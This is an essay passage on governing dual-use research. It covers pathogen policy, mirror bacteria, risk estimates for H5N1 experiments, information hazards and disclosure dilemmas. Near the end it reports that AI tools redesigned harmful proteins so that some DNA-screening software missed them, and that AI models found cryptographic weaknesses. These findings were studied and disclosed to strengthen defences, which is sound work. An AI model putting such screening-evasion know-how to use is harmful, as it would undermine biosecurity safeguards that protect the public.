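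Experts also disagree about the same experiments. Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter from George Mason University, describes the reaction when Anthropic disclosed that researchers had tried to use its AI models to plan work on bird flu and other pathogens. Some security experts found the cases alarming, while the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology. If specialists differ this much, a university committee of five will sometimes approve dangerous work or restrict harmless work.

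A list of agents avoids that problem but misses mousepox. Defining dual-use research by its consequences would cover mousepox, but an honest scientist could be unsure whether tuberculosis research counts. Detailed guidance with worked examples could reduce the uncertainty. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives agencies 90 days to set up the review body (until 18 October) and 120 days to publish such guidance (until 17 November), though another passage allows 180 days for the guidance. Suspended projects cannot resume until both are in place.

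### The World Health Organization's framework

American rules are tied to federal funding, so they do little about private laboratories in the United States and even less about those abroad. In 2022 the World Health Organization (WHO) tried to fill this gap with a global guidance framework on the responsible use of the life sciences. The framework covers accidents as well as deliberate misuse, and it addresses governments, funders, universities, publishers and scientists, regardless of who pays for the research. It asks each country to assess its own risks and build its own system, which avoids the need for a single definition of dual-use research.

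The trade-off for this breadth is that compliance is voluntary. The framework contains no bans or penalties, and WHO has no power to inspect laboratories. In *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens*, Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) saw the framework as a reminder of how many countries still lacked both awareness of the problem and the institutions to govern it.

WHO has since tried to make the framework easier to use. In September 2026, Pandora Report announced a new tool that helps governments and institutions evaluate their oversight, with risk scores and suggested next steps. By then, WHO's free online course on dual-use research, offered in seven languages, had enrolled more than 1,000 people and awarded 237 certificates. Those numbers are small for the whole world, but the course reaches scientists whose governments have no rules at all and who would learn nothing from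 a ban on American grants.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and life on Earth overwhelmingly uses just one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems would fail to recognise it and that the predators and viruses that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. If it escaped, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems.

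The danger from mirror bacteria fits the philosophers' definitions poorly. A single accident could cause the harm without anyone wanting a weapon, and Forge's definition would not cover the danger until somebody wanted one. It also differs from the danger biologists discussed at Asilomar. They resumed most of their experiments in better-contained laboratories, but many people who worry about mirror bacteria do not want anyone to make them in any laboratory.

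Opposition to creating mirror life is unusually wide. The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that nearly everyone considers it "a very, very bad idea" (quoted in Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*). ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two American funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to make mirror organisms. The US policy of July 2026 lists the creation of mirror organisms as an example of its first banned outcome. 虎嗅网 notes that no government has yet outlawed the research itself, and the American ban, like the rest of the policy, applies only to federal funding.

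It is harder to decide how far short of a mirror organism research should stop. Mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that participants at a September 2025 workshop saw large benefits and few risks in such molecules, but disagreed about how dangerous a living mirror cell would be. Several said that important evidence was missing, including evidence on how an immune system would respond and whether the cell could find enough to eat.

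Some of them wanted clear technical milestones at which work would halt while others assessed the evidence. One suggested that a mirror ribosome, the mirror version of the part of a cell that makes proteins, might be such a milestone. Others thought that natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a mirror organism, or that it was too early to choose precautions. The benefits are real and the organism is hypothetical, which is a reason to wait for better evidence before restricting the work. But some of that evidence could come only from making something close to the organism people fear, and nobody could recall the bacterium once it had spread.

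Participants in the 2025 workshop described building any artificial cell, mirror or not, as a significant challenge. By the autumn of 2026, a team at the University of Minnesota had built SpudCell, which the Pandora Report calls the first synthetic cell made from non-living chemicals that can grow and reproduce. SpudCell is not a mirror cell, but it removes one reason to think mirror cells are far off. A panel that the Pandora Report covered in June 2026 said that nobody was trying to make mirror organisms, although researchers were working on components, including mirror ribosomes.

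The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported a proposal that, before governments act, scientists and funders promise not to create mirror bacteria and negotiate an international code of conduct. These steps could prepare the way for laws and for controls on the technologies needed to make the bacteria. The promises are easier to obtain now than they would be later, because no laboratory yet has a mirror organism to give up. They would not bind researchers who refused to make them, and they would leave unclear whether a chemist with a half-finished mirror ribosome should stop. Experts met again in Singapore in late September 2026 to discuss policy.

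## Weighing an experiment's benefits against accident and misuse

The American policy of 2026 forbids some experiments outright, but for others it asks reviewers to compare the risks with the benefits. Thomas Douglas, in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, shows how they might do this with numbers. He uses expected value, which is the average of a gamble's possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. If a coin toss wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails, its expected value is $2.50, compared with zero for not playing.

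His procedure has five steps:

1. List the possible outcomes of each choice.
2. Combine them into the states of the world that might result.
3. Give each state a value and a probability.
4. Multiply each value by its probability, and add up the results for each choice.
5. Make the choice with the highest total.

In Douglas's main example, a scientist is deciding whether to study how a flu virus could start spreading through the air between people. There is a 50 percent chance that her findings lead to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives, and a 5 percent chance that terrorists use them in an attack that kills 100,000 people. Douglas assumes that nobody else would do the research and that only lives matter.

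| State of the world | Probability | Net lives saved | Probability × lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, no attack | 0.475 | 5,000 | 2,375 |
| Attack, no vaccine | 0.025 | −100,000 | −2,500 |
| Vaccine and attack | 0.025 | −95,000 | −2,375 |
| Neither | 0.475 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | −2,500 |

Doing nothing has an expected value of zero, so under the procedure she should not go ahead, even though there is a 95 percent chance that no attack would happen.

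The vaccine would save an expected 2,500 lives (half of 5,000), so the project breaks even if the chance of an attack is 2.5 percent. At 1 percent, the project would save an expected net 1,500 lives. The verdict therefore depends on whether the chance is nearer 1 percent or 5 percent, and nobody can measure it that precisely. The calculation also assumes that the vaccine would not protect people in an attack, although both involve the same virus. If the vaccine prevented every death in an attack, the total would be zero.

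### What survives the objections

Douglas asks how much of his procedure would remain if each objection to it were right, rather than trying to refute the objections.

Counting lives leaves out illness, injury and how fairly the harm is distributed. The quality-adjusted life-year, which health economists use, covers illness as well as death, but it would still leave out the loss of privacy if an attack led to intrusive security measures. Douglas suggests calculating with the best measure available and treating the result as an imperfect indicator, which other considerations can override. He does not say how much weight those considerations should have, but points out that any other method would have the same difficulty.

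He gives a similar answer to the objection that the probabilities are uncertain. His answer is reasonable when the estimates are roughly right. A firm that has sold thousands of walking robots could find out how many buyers have armed them, and use that rate to predict how many of the next thousand will. We have no such record for attacks with new viruses, so the total in the example indicates very little. The calculation is still useful because it shows that the scientist would have to believe the chance of an attack is below 2.5 percent in order to go ahead.

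People's estimates may also be biased, because people tend to exaggerate risks they remember vividly and to overlook the difference between a large number of deaths and a very large one. A scientist who wants to do the experiment may play down its dangers. Douglas replies that people who rely on intuition have the same biases, and that writing the numbers down lets others spot the biases.

Calculating all this for every experiment would take a lot of time and expertise. Scientists could instead follow a simple rule, such as going ahead unless a regulation forbids it, and leave the calculations for hard cases to a committee. Scientists would no longer use expected value to make each decision, but it could still be the standard for choosing the rule. A good rule would usually lead people to the option with the highest expected value without requiring too much time or expertise.

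The remaining two objections are more fundamental, because they deny that the option with the highest expected value is always right. First, defenders of double effect might argue that intentions matter, so a harm that a scientist foresees but does not intend, and that someone else chooses to commit, should count for less. Second, it can be right to avoid risk. Suppose that publishing a finding is as likely to do 100 units of harm as 100 units of good. Its expected value is zero, the same as not publishing, but many people would think it better not to publish.

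Douglas suggests that anyone who accepts these objections could start with plain expected value and add further weights. In his example, the project breaks even at a 2.5 percent chance of an attack. Counting deaths caused by a terrorist half as much would raise that threshold to 5 percent, and counting them double, as a cautious person might, would lower it to 1.25 percent. These are real moral disagreements, but each changes the threshold only by a factor of two, whereas two estimates of the chance of disaster in the dispute over flu experiments differed by a factor of about 40 million.

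### Two estimates of a laboratory accident

The H5N1 bird flu virus has killed up to 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it does not spread easily from person to person. In 2011 scientists learned that researchers, including Ron Fouchier at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers wanted to find out whether the virus could cause a human pandemic and what warning signs to look for. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later. In 2014 the US government stopped funding new work of this kind.

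Two supporters of that decision, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), estimated how many deaths to expect from accidents in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. American high-containment laboratories had reported four worker infections between 2004 and 2010, over no more than 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives each laboratory at least a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at 5 to 60 percent, based partly on a simulation study, *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Past flu pandemics have infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and they assumed that the new virus would kill 1 to 60 percent of those infected.

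Multiplying these figures gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many years. In almost all of them nobody would die, and very rarely many millions would. (The article as first published gives the smallest pandemic toll as 2 million, but its own inputs give about 17 million, which is also roughly what the figure of 2,000 requires.) Records from one American institute's laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, suggested a higher toll of 10,000 to more than 10 million deaths per full-time worker per year.

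In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, a letter of January 2015, Fouchier started from the same American reports but adjusted the infection rate for his own laboratory. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the rate for viruses at less than one in 70,000 worker-years. He then divided it by 10 for airtight cabinets, protective equipment and trained staff who work in pairs, by about 3 for vaccination, and by 5 for the antiviral drugs that staff take after any possible exposure. Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected an infection there less than once in a million years.

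He began with the same 5 to 60 percent for the chance that an infected worker would pass the virus on. He divided this by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would give off less virus, by another 100 because the worker would be in quarantine, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection in a laboratory-year | At least 0.2% | Less than 1 in 1 million |
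| Chance that it spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
| Chance of both | 0.01% to 0.1% | Less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Deaths if it spreads | About 17 million to 1.4 billion | Fewer, but he gives no figure |

On Fouchier's figures, even a virus that could kill 1.4 billion people would cause an expected four deaths a century.

Their estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000 for the chance of an infection and 20,000 for the chance that it spreads. Much of this gap depends on Fouchier's assumption that any infection would happen to one of his own staff and be noticed in time. A worker whose infection goes unnoticed gets no drugs and does not go into quarantine. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine would make the risk of spread only about nine times smaller, not a hundred times.

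Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* casts doubt on this assumption. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that came to light in 2014, staff moved dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they wrongly believed it was safe. Even the best equipment and training in those laboratories could not have protected people in the laboratories that received the material.

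They also call Fouchier's factor of 10 for better equipment and training arbitrary, and estimate that drugs and vaccination would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times. Workers in the original reports often had vaccines and prompt treatment too, so he partly counts the same protection twice. Even when no infections have been recorded, the true rate could be as high as about three divided by the number of laboratory-years observed. For 2,044 laboratory-years, that is 0.15 percent, hardly lower than the 0.2 percent he wanted to replace.

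Their most general point is that a tiny probability is only as reliable as the model that produced it. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that Fouchier's model is badly wrong and the true risk of a pandemic is 0.01 percent a year. That possibility alone would raise the overall risk to one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his estimate.

Lipsitch and Inglesby are surely right that the figure of 33 billion years is not believable. Fouchier is also right that his laboratory was safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accept that a full assessment should take this into account. None of the 11 laboratory infections reported in the American data spread to anyone else, but this is weak evidence about flu, since none involved a virus. If one accepts Fouchier's factor of 10 for equipment and training, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's factor of 8 for drugs and vaccination, the expected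 toll for one laboratory would still be between 25 and 17,500 deaths a year.

Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, also disputed the low estimate. He estimated a 3 in 100,000 chance that an infection would reach the community and start a pandemic. If a pandemic killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths. Fouchier (2015) replied that Dutch and American inspectors had audited his laboratory, and argued that the same objections would apply to research on natural pathogens. But an accident with natural H5N1 is less likely to start a pandemic, because the virus does not spread easily between people.

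### What the experiments are worth

Fouchier pointed out that natural flu pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. This is true even on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, but it supports the experiments only if they make natural pandemics rarer or less deadly. One pandemic every 30 years is a chance of about 3.3 percent a year. If all pandemics were equally deadly, a laboratory that adds 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points to that chance would have to reduce the natural risk by 0.3 to 3 percent of its present size to break even.

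Health officials use the results of the ferret experiments to decide which animal viruses to worry about, but Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that this has improved their decisions, because nobody had shown that it did. Fouchier argues that a virus adapted to ferrets may not spread well among people, but that would reduce the experiments' benefit as well as their risk. Suppose only a quarter of the viruses that spread between ferrets would be dangerous to people. The risk from an accident would fall to a quarter, but three out of four alarms that officials raised based on the results would be false.

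Lipsitch and Inglesby also argue that the experiments should be compared with other uses of the same money, such as other flu research, vaccines or surveillance, rather than with doing nothing. Those alternatives might lead to unexpected discoveries too. If, in Douglas's example, a safer project had a 40 percent chance of producing the same vaccine, with no risk of an attack, it would save an expected 2,000 lives. The risky project would then be the better choice only if the chance of an attack were below 0.5 percent. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, take a similar test from the Nuremberg Code, a set of rules for research on people. The benefits of a dangerous experiment must be large enough to offset the risk, and there must be no safer way to get them.

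### Keeping misuse separate

During the funding pause, the US government commissioned a fuller assessment from the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific, which completed it in 2016. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarises the results. Gryphon estimated a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance per year that an accident in this kind of research in the US would cause a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby's similar range is for a single laboratory. Gryphon also estimated that an escaped flu virus of an existing type could kill between 4 million and 80 million people.

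Combining those ranges gives between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year for the whole country, although an enhanced virus might be deadlier than an existing one. At the upper end, Gryphon uses the same probability as Lipsitch and Inglesby, 0.1 percent, so their expected tolls differ only because they disagree about how many people a pandemic would kill. Better evidence on accidents would help estimate the probability. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017), which two members of Gryphon's staff wrote about the assessment, called for more basic research on laboratory safety.

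Gryphon judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* therefore doubles the accident figure, then multiplies it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research happens in the US. This gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. The doubling is the weakest step because, as *Gain-of-Function Research* notes, accidents have left a historical record, whereas misuse depends on the unpredictable decisions of people who may not yet have thought of it. Lipsitch and Inglesby left misuse out of their total and asked for experts to analyze it separately.

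Even if someone could estimate the risks of both accident and misuse, it would make sense to keep them apart, because they require different precautions and last for different lengths of time. Airtight cabinets protect against a spill, but not against an employee who wants to steal the virus. An accident can happen only while a laboratory has the virus, but once a method is public, someone could use it decades later. If the chance of misuse were 0.1 percent a year, the cumulative chance would pass the 2.5 percent threshold in Douglas's example after about 25 years and reach almost 5 percent after 50.

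### The precautionary principle

Since the numbers are so uncertain, some people prefer a rule that relies on them less. The best known is the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. Steve Clarke, in his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, notes that there are at least 20 versions of it, and distinguishes three main kinds by what they do to ordinary cost-benefit analysis:

- **Counting uncertain harms.** Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage.
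- **Shifting the burden of proof.** Under the Wingspread Statement of 1998, the people who propose a risky activity have to show that it is safe.
- **Stopping the activity.** A 1994 declaration on protecting the seas holds that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is sufficient to stop an activity.

The last kind of precautionary principle replaces cost-benefit analysis, and Clarke thinks it is self-defeating. A country that is short of energy could build nuclear plants, burn more fossil fuel or ask people to use less power. The first risks an accident, the second worsens climate change, and the third might cause unrest, so the principle forbids all three. It could also forbid both running the flu experiments, because a virus might escape, and cancelling them, because the world might be less prepared for a natural pandemic. Its defenders could apply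 it only to risks above some threshold, but Clarke replies that they rarely know enough to set the threshold correctly.

He thinks people overlook this problem because they apply the principle to one option at a time. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and about 350 more people than usual died on the roads in the next three months. That is more than the 266 passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. Calling a decision a "dual-use dilemma" may make this worse, because it suggests that the only options are to do the research or not. There might be other options, such as several possible drugs with overlapping benefits and different risks.

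Clarke also criticises a version that Kuhlau and colleagues wrote for the life sciences. It requires scientists to take precautions when there is "serious and credible concern" about a threat to health or security. He finds it too vague to tell which of the three kinds they meant.

The milder versions are more helpful for the flu experiments. Under the Rio version, a committee could not ignore misuse just because nobody can measure it. Under the Wingspread version, Fouchier would have to justify his factors of 10 and 100, which seems fair, since he knew his laboratory better than his critics did. But neither version specifies how much evidence of safety is enough. No laboratory can prove that an accident will never happen, so a committee still has to decide how much risk to accept, and for what benefit.

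### Forge's two tiers

Forge's rule that only preventing harm can justify risking it would restrict which benefits count. In his chapter of Rappert and Selgelid, he bases the rule on two tiers of responsibility. Researchers have a strict duty to avoid harmful research but are only encouraged to do research that prevents harm. The difference arises because Forge follows the philosopher Bernard Gert, who holds that morality has to be impartial, and a person can avoid harming anyone but can't help everyone.

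Under Douglas's procedure, a large enough gain in knowledge or convenience could in principle outweigh some deaths. Forge holds that no such gain could, and that the freedom to do research has no special value of its own. His view would rule out a project that risked an epidemic to make a cosmetic cheaper, however many people enjoyed the result.

The rule makes less difference in the cases that people argue about. The vaccine in Douglas's example prevents harm, so Forge would let the scientist cite it. Fouchier also defended his experiments as a way to prevent pandemics, and his critics mainly objected that the experiments were unlikely to do so. Forge asks for "an assessment of the costs versus the benefits" when a project might either cure a disease or make it worse, so someone still has to estimate how likely each result is.

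Forge's rule helps decide what to do when those estimates are poor. It requires the scientist to justify going ahead with more than a vague promise of useful knowledge. If the project does go ahead, Forge thinks she must also tightly control the results, sharing them with trusted colleagues instead of publishing them openly.

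## When findings should be withheld

Forge's advice to share dangerous results only with trusted colleagues conflicts with scientists' normal practice of publishing. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the underlying problem an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information, either because the information itself does harm or because it helps somebody do harm.

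Bostrom distinguishes many kinds of information hazard, and three of them apply to the walking robot. If the designer of the gun mount posts her drawings online, she creates a data hazard, because a buyer can copy them exactly. If she writes only that a camera rail could hold a rifle, she creates an idea hazard, because a buyer with a workshop can do the rest. If a newspaper puts her remark on its front page, it creates an attention hazard, because anyone could have found the remark before, but few people would have known it was worth looking for. Taking down the drawings would therefore remove only part of the risk.

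### What openness is for

One reason to publish is that other people can find the mistakes. Lipsitch and Inglesby could challenge Fouchier's estimate of the risk from his laboratory only because he had printed the numbers he multiplied to get it, instead of simply announcing that the risk was negligible.

Publication also helps people protect themselves. A company can't repair a flaw it has never heard of, and a health ministry can't watch for a mutation nobody has described. The author often doesn't know who will find the remedy, so sharing the finding only with trusted colleagues may leave out the person with the best idea.

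Scientists get jobs and grants for what they publish, and a secret discovery earns them very little. A career is a poor reason to risk an epidemic, but people who lose by keeping quiet tend to find reasons to speak, so a system of secrecy that gives them no credit probably won't last. Secrecy can also be unfair to countries that supply virus samples, since they have a strong claim to see what others learn from them. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the WHO, complaining that companies elsewhere would turn them into vaccines its own people couldn't afford.

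Most of these benefits don't require everybody to read everything at once. A few competent critics can check a calculation, and a journal can record the date of a discovery while agreeing to withhold the paper. Help from strangers is the exception, since researchers can't get it by showing a paper only to people they already know.

### Between publishing and silence

The main argument for withholding a finding is that it can still be published later, but can't be taken back once it is published. This favors some delay when there is uncertainty, as long as the delay does little harm. Sometimes it does a lot of harm, because people may die of a disease while a paper that would have helped them goes unpublished.

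An author who doesn't want to publish everything immediately has several options besides silence:

- **Delay.** She can wait until a remedy is ready. This works best when somebody is actually preparing one.
- **Redaction.** She can publish the conclusion without the details that others would need to repeat the work. The idea hazard remains, and experts can often fill in the gaps.
- **Restricted access.** She can give the details to people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked. An organisation then has to go on checking, perhaps for decades.
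- **Telling those at risk first.** Software researchers call this coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the company that can repair it, wait for a fixed period, often 90 days, and then publish. The deadline matters because a company that faces none may never pay for the repair.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five laboratories make the same discovery, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All five mean well. Each considers the question independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging publication safe. The chance that any one laboratory holds back is 0.9, so the chance that all five do is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 0.59. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore:

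1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

If five laboratories decide independently whether to release a dangerous finding, and each has a 90 percent chance of withholding it, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will release it. With 20 laboratories, the chance is 88 percent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When anyone can act alone, the outcome depends on the most optimistic person, who is often mistaken.

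Suppose five laboratories can each publish a dangerous finding, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to do so. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 41 percent. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes several remedies. If the laboratories can talk to one another, they should compare reasons before anyone acts, because one of them may have noticed a danger that the others missed. If they can't talk, each should demand more evidence than it would if it were deciding alone. To bring the overall risk down to 10 percent, each would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2 percent. Bidders at auctions have a similar problem. When nobody knows what an oil field is worth, the winner is usually whoever overestimated it most, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. The laboratories could also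 let a majority vote or a regulator decide.

But deferring to others also suppresses good work. Suppose the five laboratories make a safe and valuable discovery that looks alarming at first, so each has only a 60 percent chance of recognising that it is safe. The table compares four rules for deciding whether to publish.

| Rule | Chance that the harmful finding gets out | Chance that the valuable finding gets out |
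|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory may publish | 41% | 99% |
| Two must agree | 8% | 91% |
| Three must agree | 0.9% | 68% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 8% |

On these figures, asking for a second opinion removes most of the danger with little loss, while giving everyone a veto blocks nearly all the good work. Bostrom and his co-authors recognise that a veto produces the same curse in reverse, since the most timid person then decides for everyone. The figures assume that the laboratories judge independently. Scientists who trained together and read the same journals will often make the same mistake, and if all five laboratories always agreed, the harmful finding would have a 10 percent chance of getting out under every rule.

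An engineer who warns the public about her firm's product after her colleagues have kept quiet is also acting alone. But she has less reason to defer to them than the five laboratories have to defer to one another, because colleagues who fear for their jobs may stay silent even if they agree with her. Their silence is therefore poor evidence that the product is safe.

### Who gains more from publication

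All this assumes that somebody can tell which findings are harmful. Publishing a finding helps both attackers and defenders, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) suggests comparing the two effects. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe wrote the paper to help AI researchers decide what to release.

How much publishing a finding helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they have the skill and equipment to use it. Its benefit to defenders depends on whether they can put effort into finding a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to deliver to everyone who needs it.

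Disclosing a software flaw usually passes this test. Criminals search for flaws constantly and may already know about this one. Once the company hears of it, a programmer can often write a repair in days, and an update can reach millions of machines overnight. Disclosing a finding about a pathogen usually fails the test, because few attackers would have made the discovery themselves, a vaccine takes months or years to develop if one is possible at all, and health workers then have to give it to people one at a time. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn researchers in other fields against simply copying the habits of computer security, where disclosure has worked well.

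In deciding whether to withhold a finding, how quickly the problem can be fixed seems to matter more than which field it belongs to. A hospital may run a scanner for years on software that nobody updates, while some biological defences are computer programs that a company can update in an afternoon. If a stranger can take control of the walking robot over the internet, the firm can send out a repair, but no update will stop people from mounting rifles on the rails of robots it has already sold.

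Shevlane and Dafoe do not say how to weigh these factors against one another, and some of them require guesses about what attackers know. But an author can use their questions to identify what to estimate, which makes them more helpful than general advice to balance openness against security.

### Fission in 1939 and 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, and when he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he saw that a bomb might be possible. In February, according to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a Secret* (1976), Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. By March, teams in Paris and New York had both found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which a chain reaction needs.

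Szilard and several colleagues wanted to keep findings about the neutrons released by splitting uranium atoms secret. Enrico Fermi, who led other work in New York, disliked secrecy but agreed, and the New York teams asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published. When the Americans appealed to him, he replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since the American press had already reported related work. In April his team published an estimate of how many neutrons each split atom releases, and the New York teams gave up and published too. By the end of the month, German physicists had alerted two government departments to the possibilities of uranium.

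This is close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse, because one team's refusal was enough to undo everyone else's restraint. But Joliot-Curie had a serious argument that if the essential facts were already out, keeping quiet would deny his team credit and protect nobody. Germany also had excellent physicists who could have repeated the measurements, so secrecy might have delayed them by only a few months.

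Szilard's idea worked better in 1940, after war had broken out. The physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send him papers on uranium, and a committee asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. Journals printed many of these after the war with the dates they were received, so the authors kept credit. Szilard also helped persuade Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite was suitable for a reactor. German scientists later got a misleading result for graphite, and their project came to depend on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much difference this made.

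Withholding findings can itself reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on fission. He concluded that those countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to build one.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011 Fouchier's team submitted its paper on H5N1 bird flu to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted a similar one to *Nature*. That December, the US advisory board that had defined "dual use research of concern" recommended for the first time that journals print the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

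Health officials in countries with infected poultry had good reason to see the withheld details, so they would know which mutations to look for, but nobody had a system for deciding who could read the full papers. American export law made it hard to send unpublished details abroad, although it didn't restrict published research in this way. Fouchier had also described his main result at a conference in Malta in September, so the idea was already public.

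In February 2012, participants at a WHO-convened meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March, the advisory board reviewed revised versions and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's, partly because the revisions made the danger look smaller and the benefit to surveillance clearer. The Dutch government then insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

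The case for redaction was fairly good when judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, since a pandemic vaccine would take months to reach most people and few attackers could have done the work themselves. Redaction failed mainly because nobody had prepared a way to carry it out, and a committee can't set up a trusted international system for sharing the withheld details in the few weeks while two journals wait for an answer.

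### Designed proteins and DNA screening

By 2025 such a system existed for a different kind of finding. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025) that AI could redesign harmful proteins in ways that some of this software missed. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

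Horvitz and Wittmann work at Microsoft, and the team handled the problem like a software flaw. They first told government officials and the makers of the screening programs, and spent months helping to improve the programs before publishing. The improved programs caught, on average, about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work, but they protect people only if DNA companies use them.

The paper explains the problem openly, but access to its most sensitive data and code is tiered. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, checks who applicants are and why they want the material, and asks for more assurance for more dangerous material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the arrangement, which resolves the practical problem that ruled out redaction in 2012. It doesn't remove the idea hazard, because a skilled reader now knows that such designs can get past screening and might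 produce new designs. It also lets one organisation decide which scientists are trustworthy, which could shut out good researchers at little-known institutions. These drawbacks seem acceptable because the defenders had a fix ready before anyone else read about the flaw.

### Cryptography in 2026

Encryption depends on mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. In 2026, AI models began to find shortcuts. Anthropic published some of these results in full and kept others secret.

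Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, describes two results from an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview. The first is a weakness in HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which computers use to check that a website or message is authentic. The second is a faster attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Researchers study weakened versions to estimate how safe the full cipher is. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the weakness in June and gave the US government and industry advance copies before releasing both papers and code that demonstrates the attack on HAWK.

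The paper describing an attack on HAWK did not require anyone to change working software. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* that HAWK was only a proposal, although it was well on the way to becoming a possible standard. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything, so an attacker had nothing to gain from the paper, but the people choosing the standard needed to know about the attack. Green also notes that the attack extends well-known tools, so somebody else might have found it before long.

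Anthropic had another reason to want outside readers. The model found the AES result in about a week, but two of the company's researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The company ended by asking how researchers should react if a model found a flaw that immediately affected real systems. It thought academics, governments and industry would have to answer together.

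On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told them of discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and promptly told the government. The companies did not name the algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

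Between these two disclosures, Anthropic published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematics behind several newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to resist future quantum computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, came out the same day because Anthropic had shown several of them the work two weeks earlier.

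| | July | 30 November | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the finding affects | A proposed scheme and a weakened cipher | Some post-quantum schemes, but only in theory | Cryptography in use |
| Who heard before the public | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry | Outside cryptographers | The US government |
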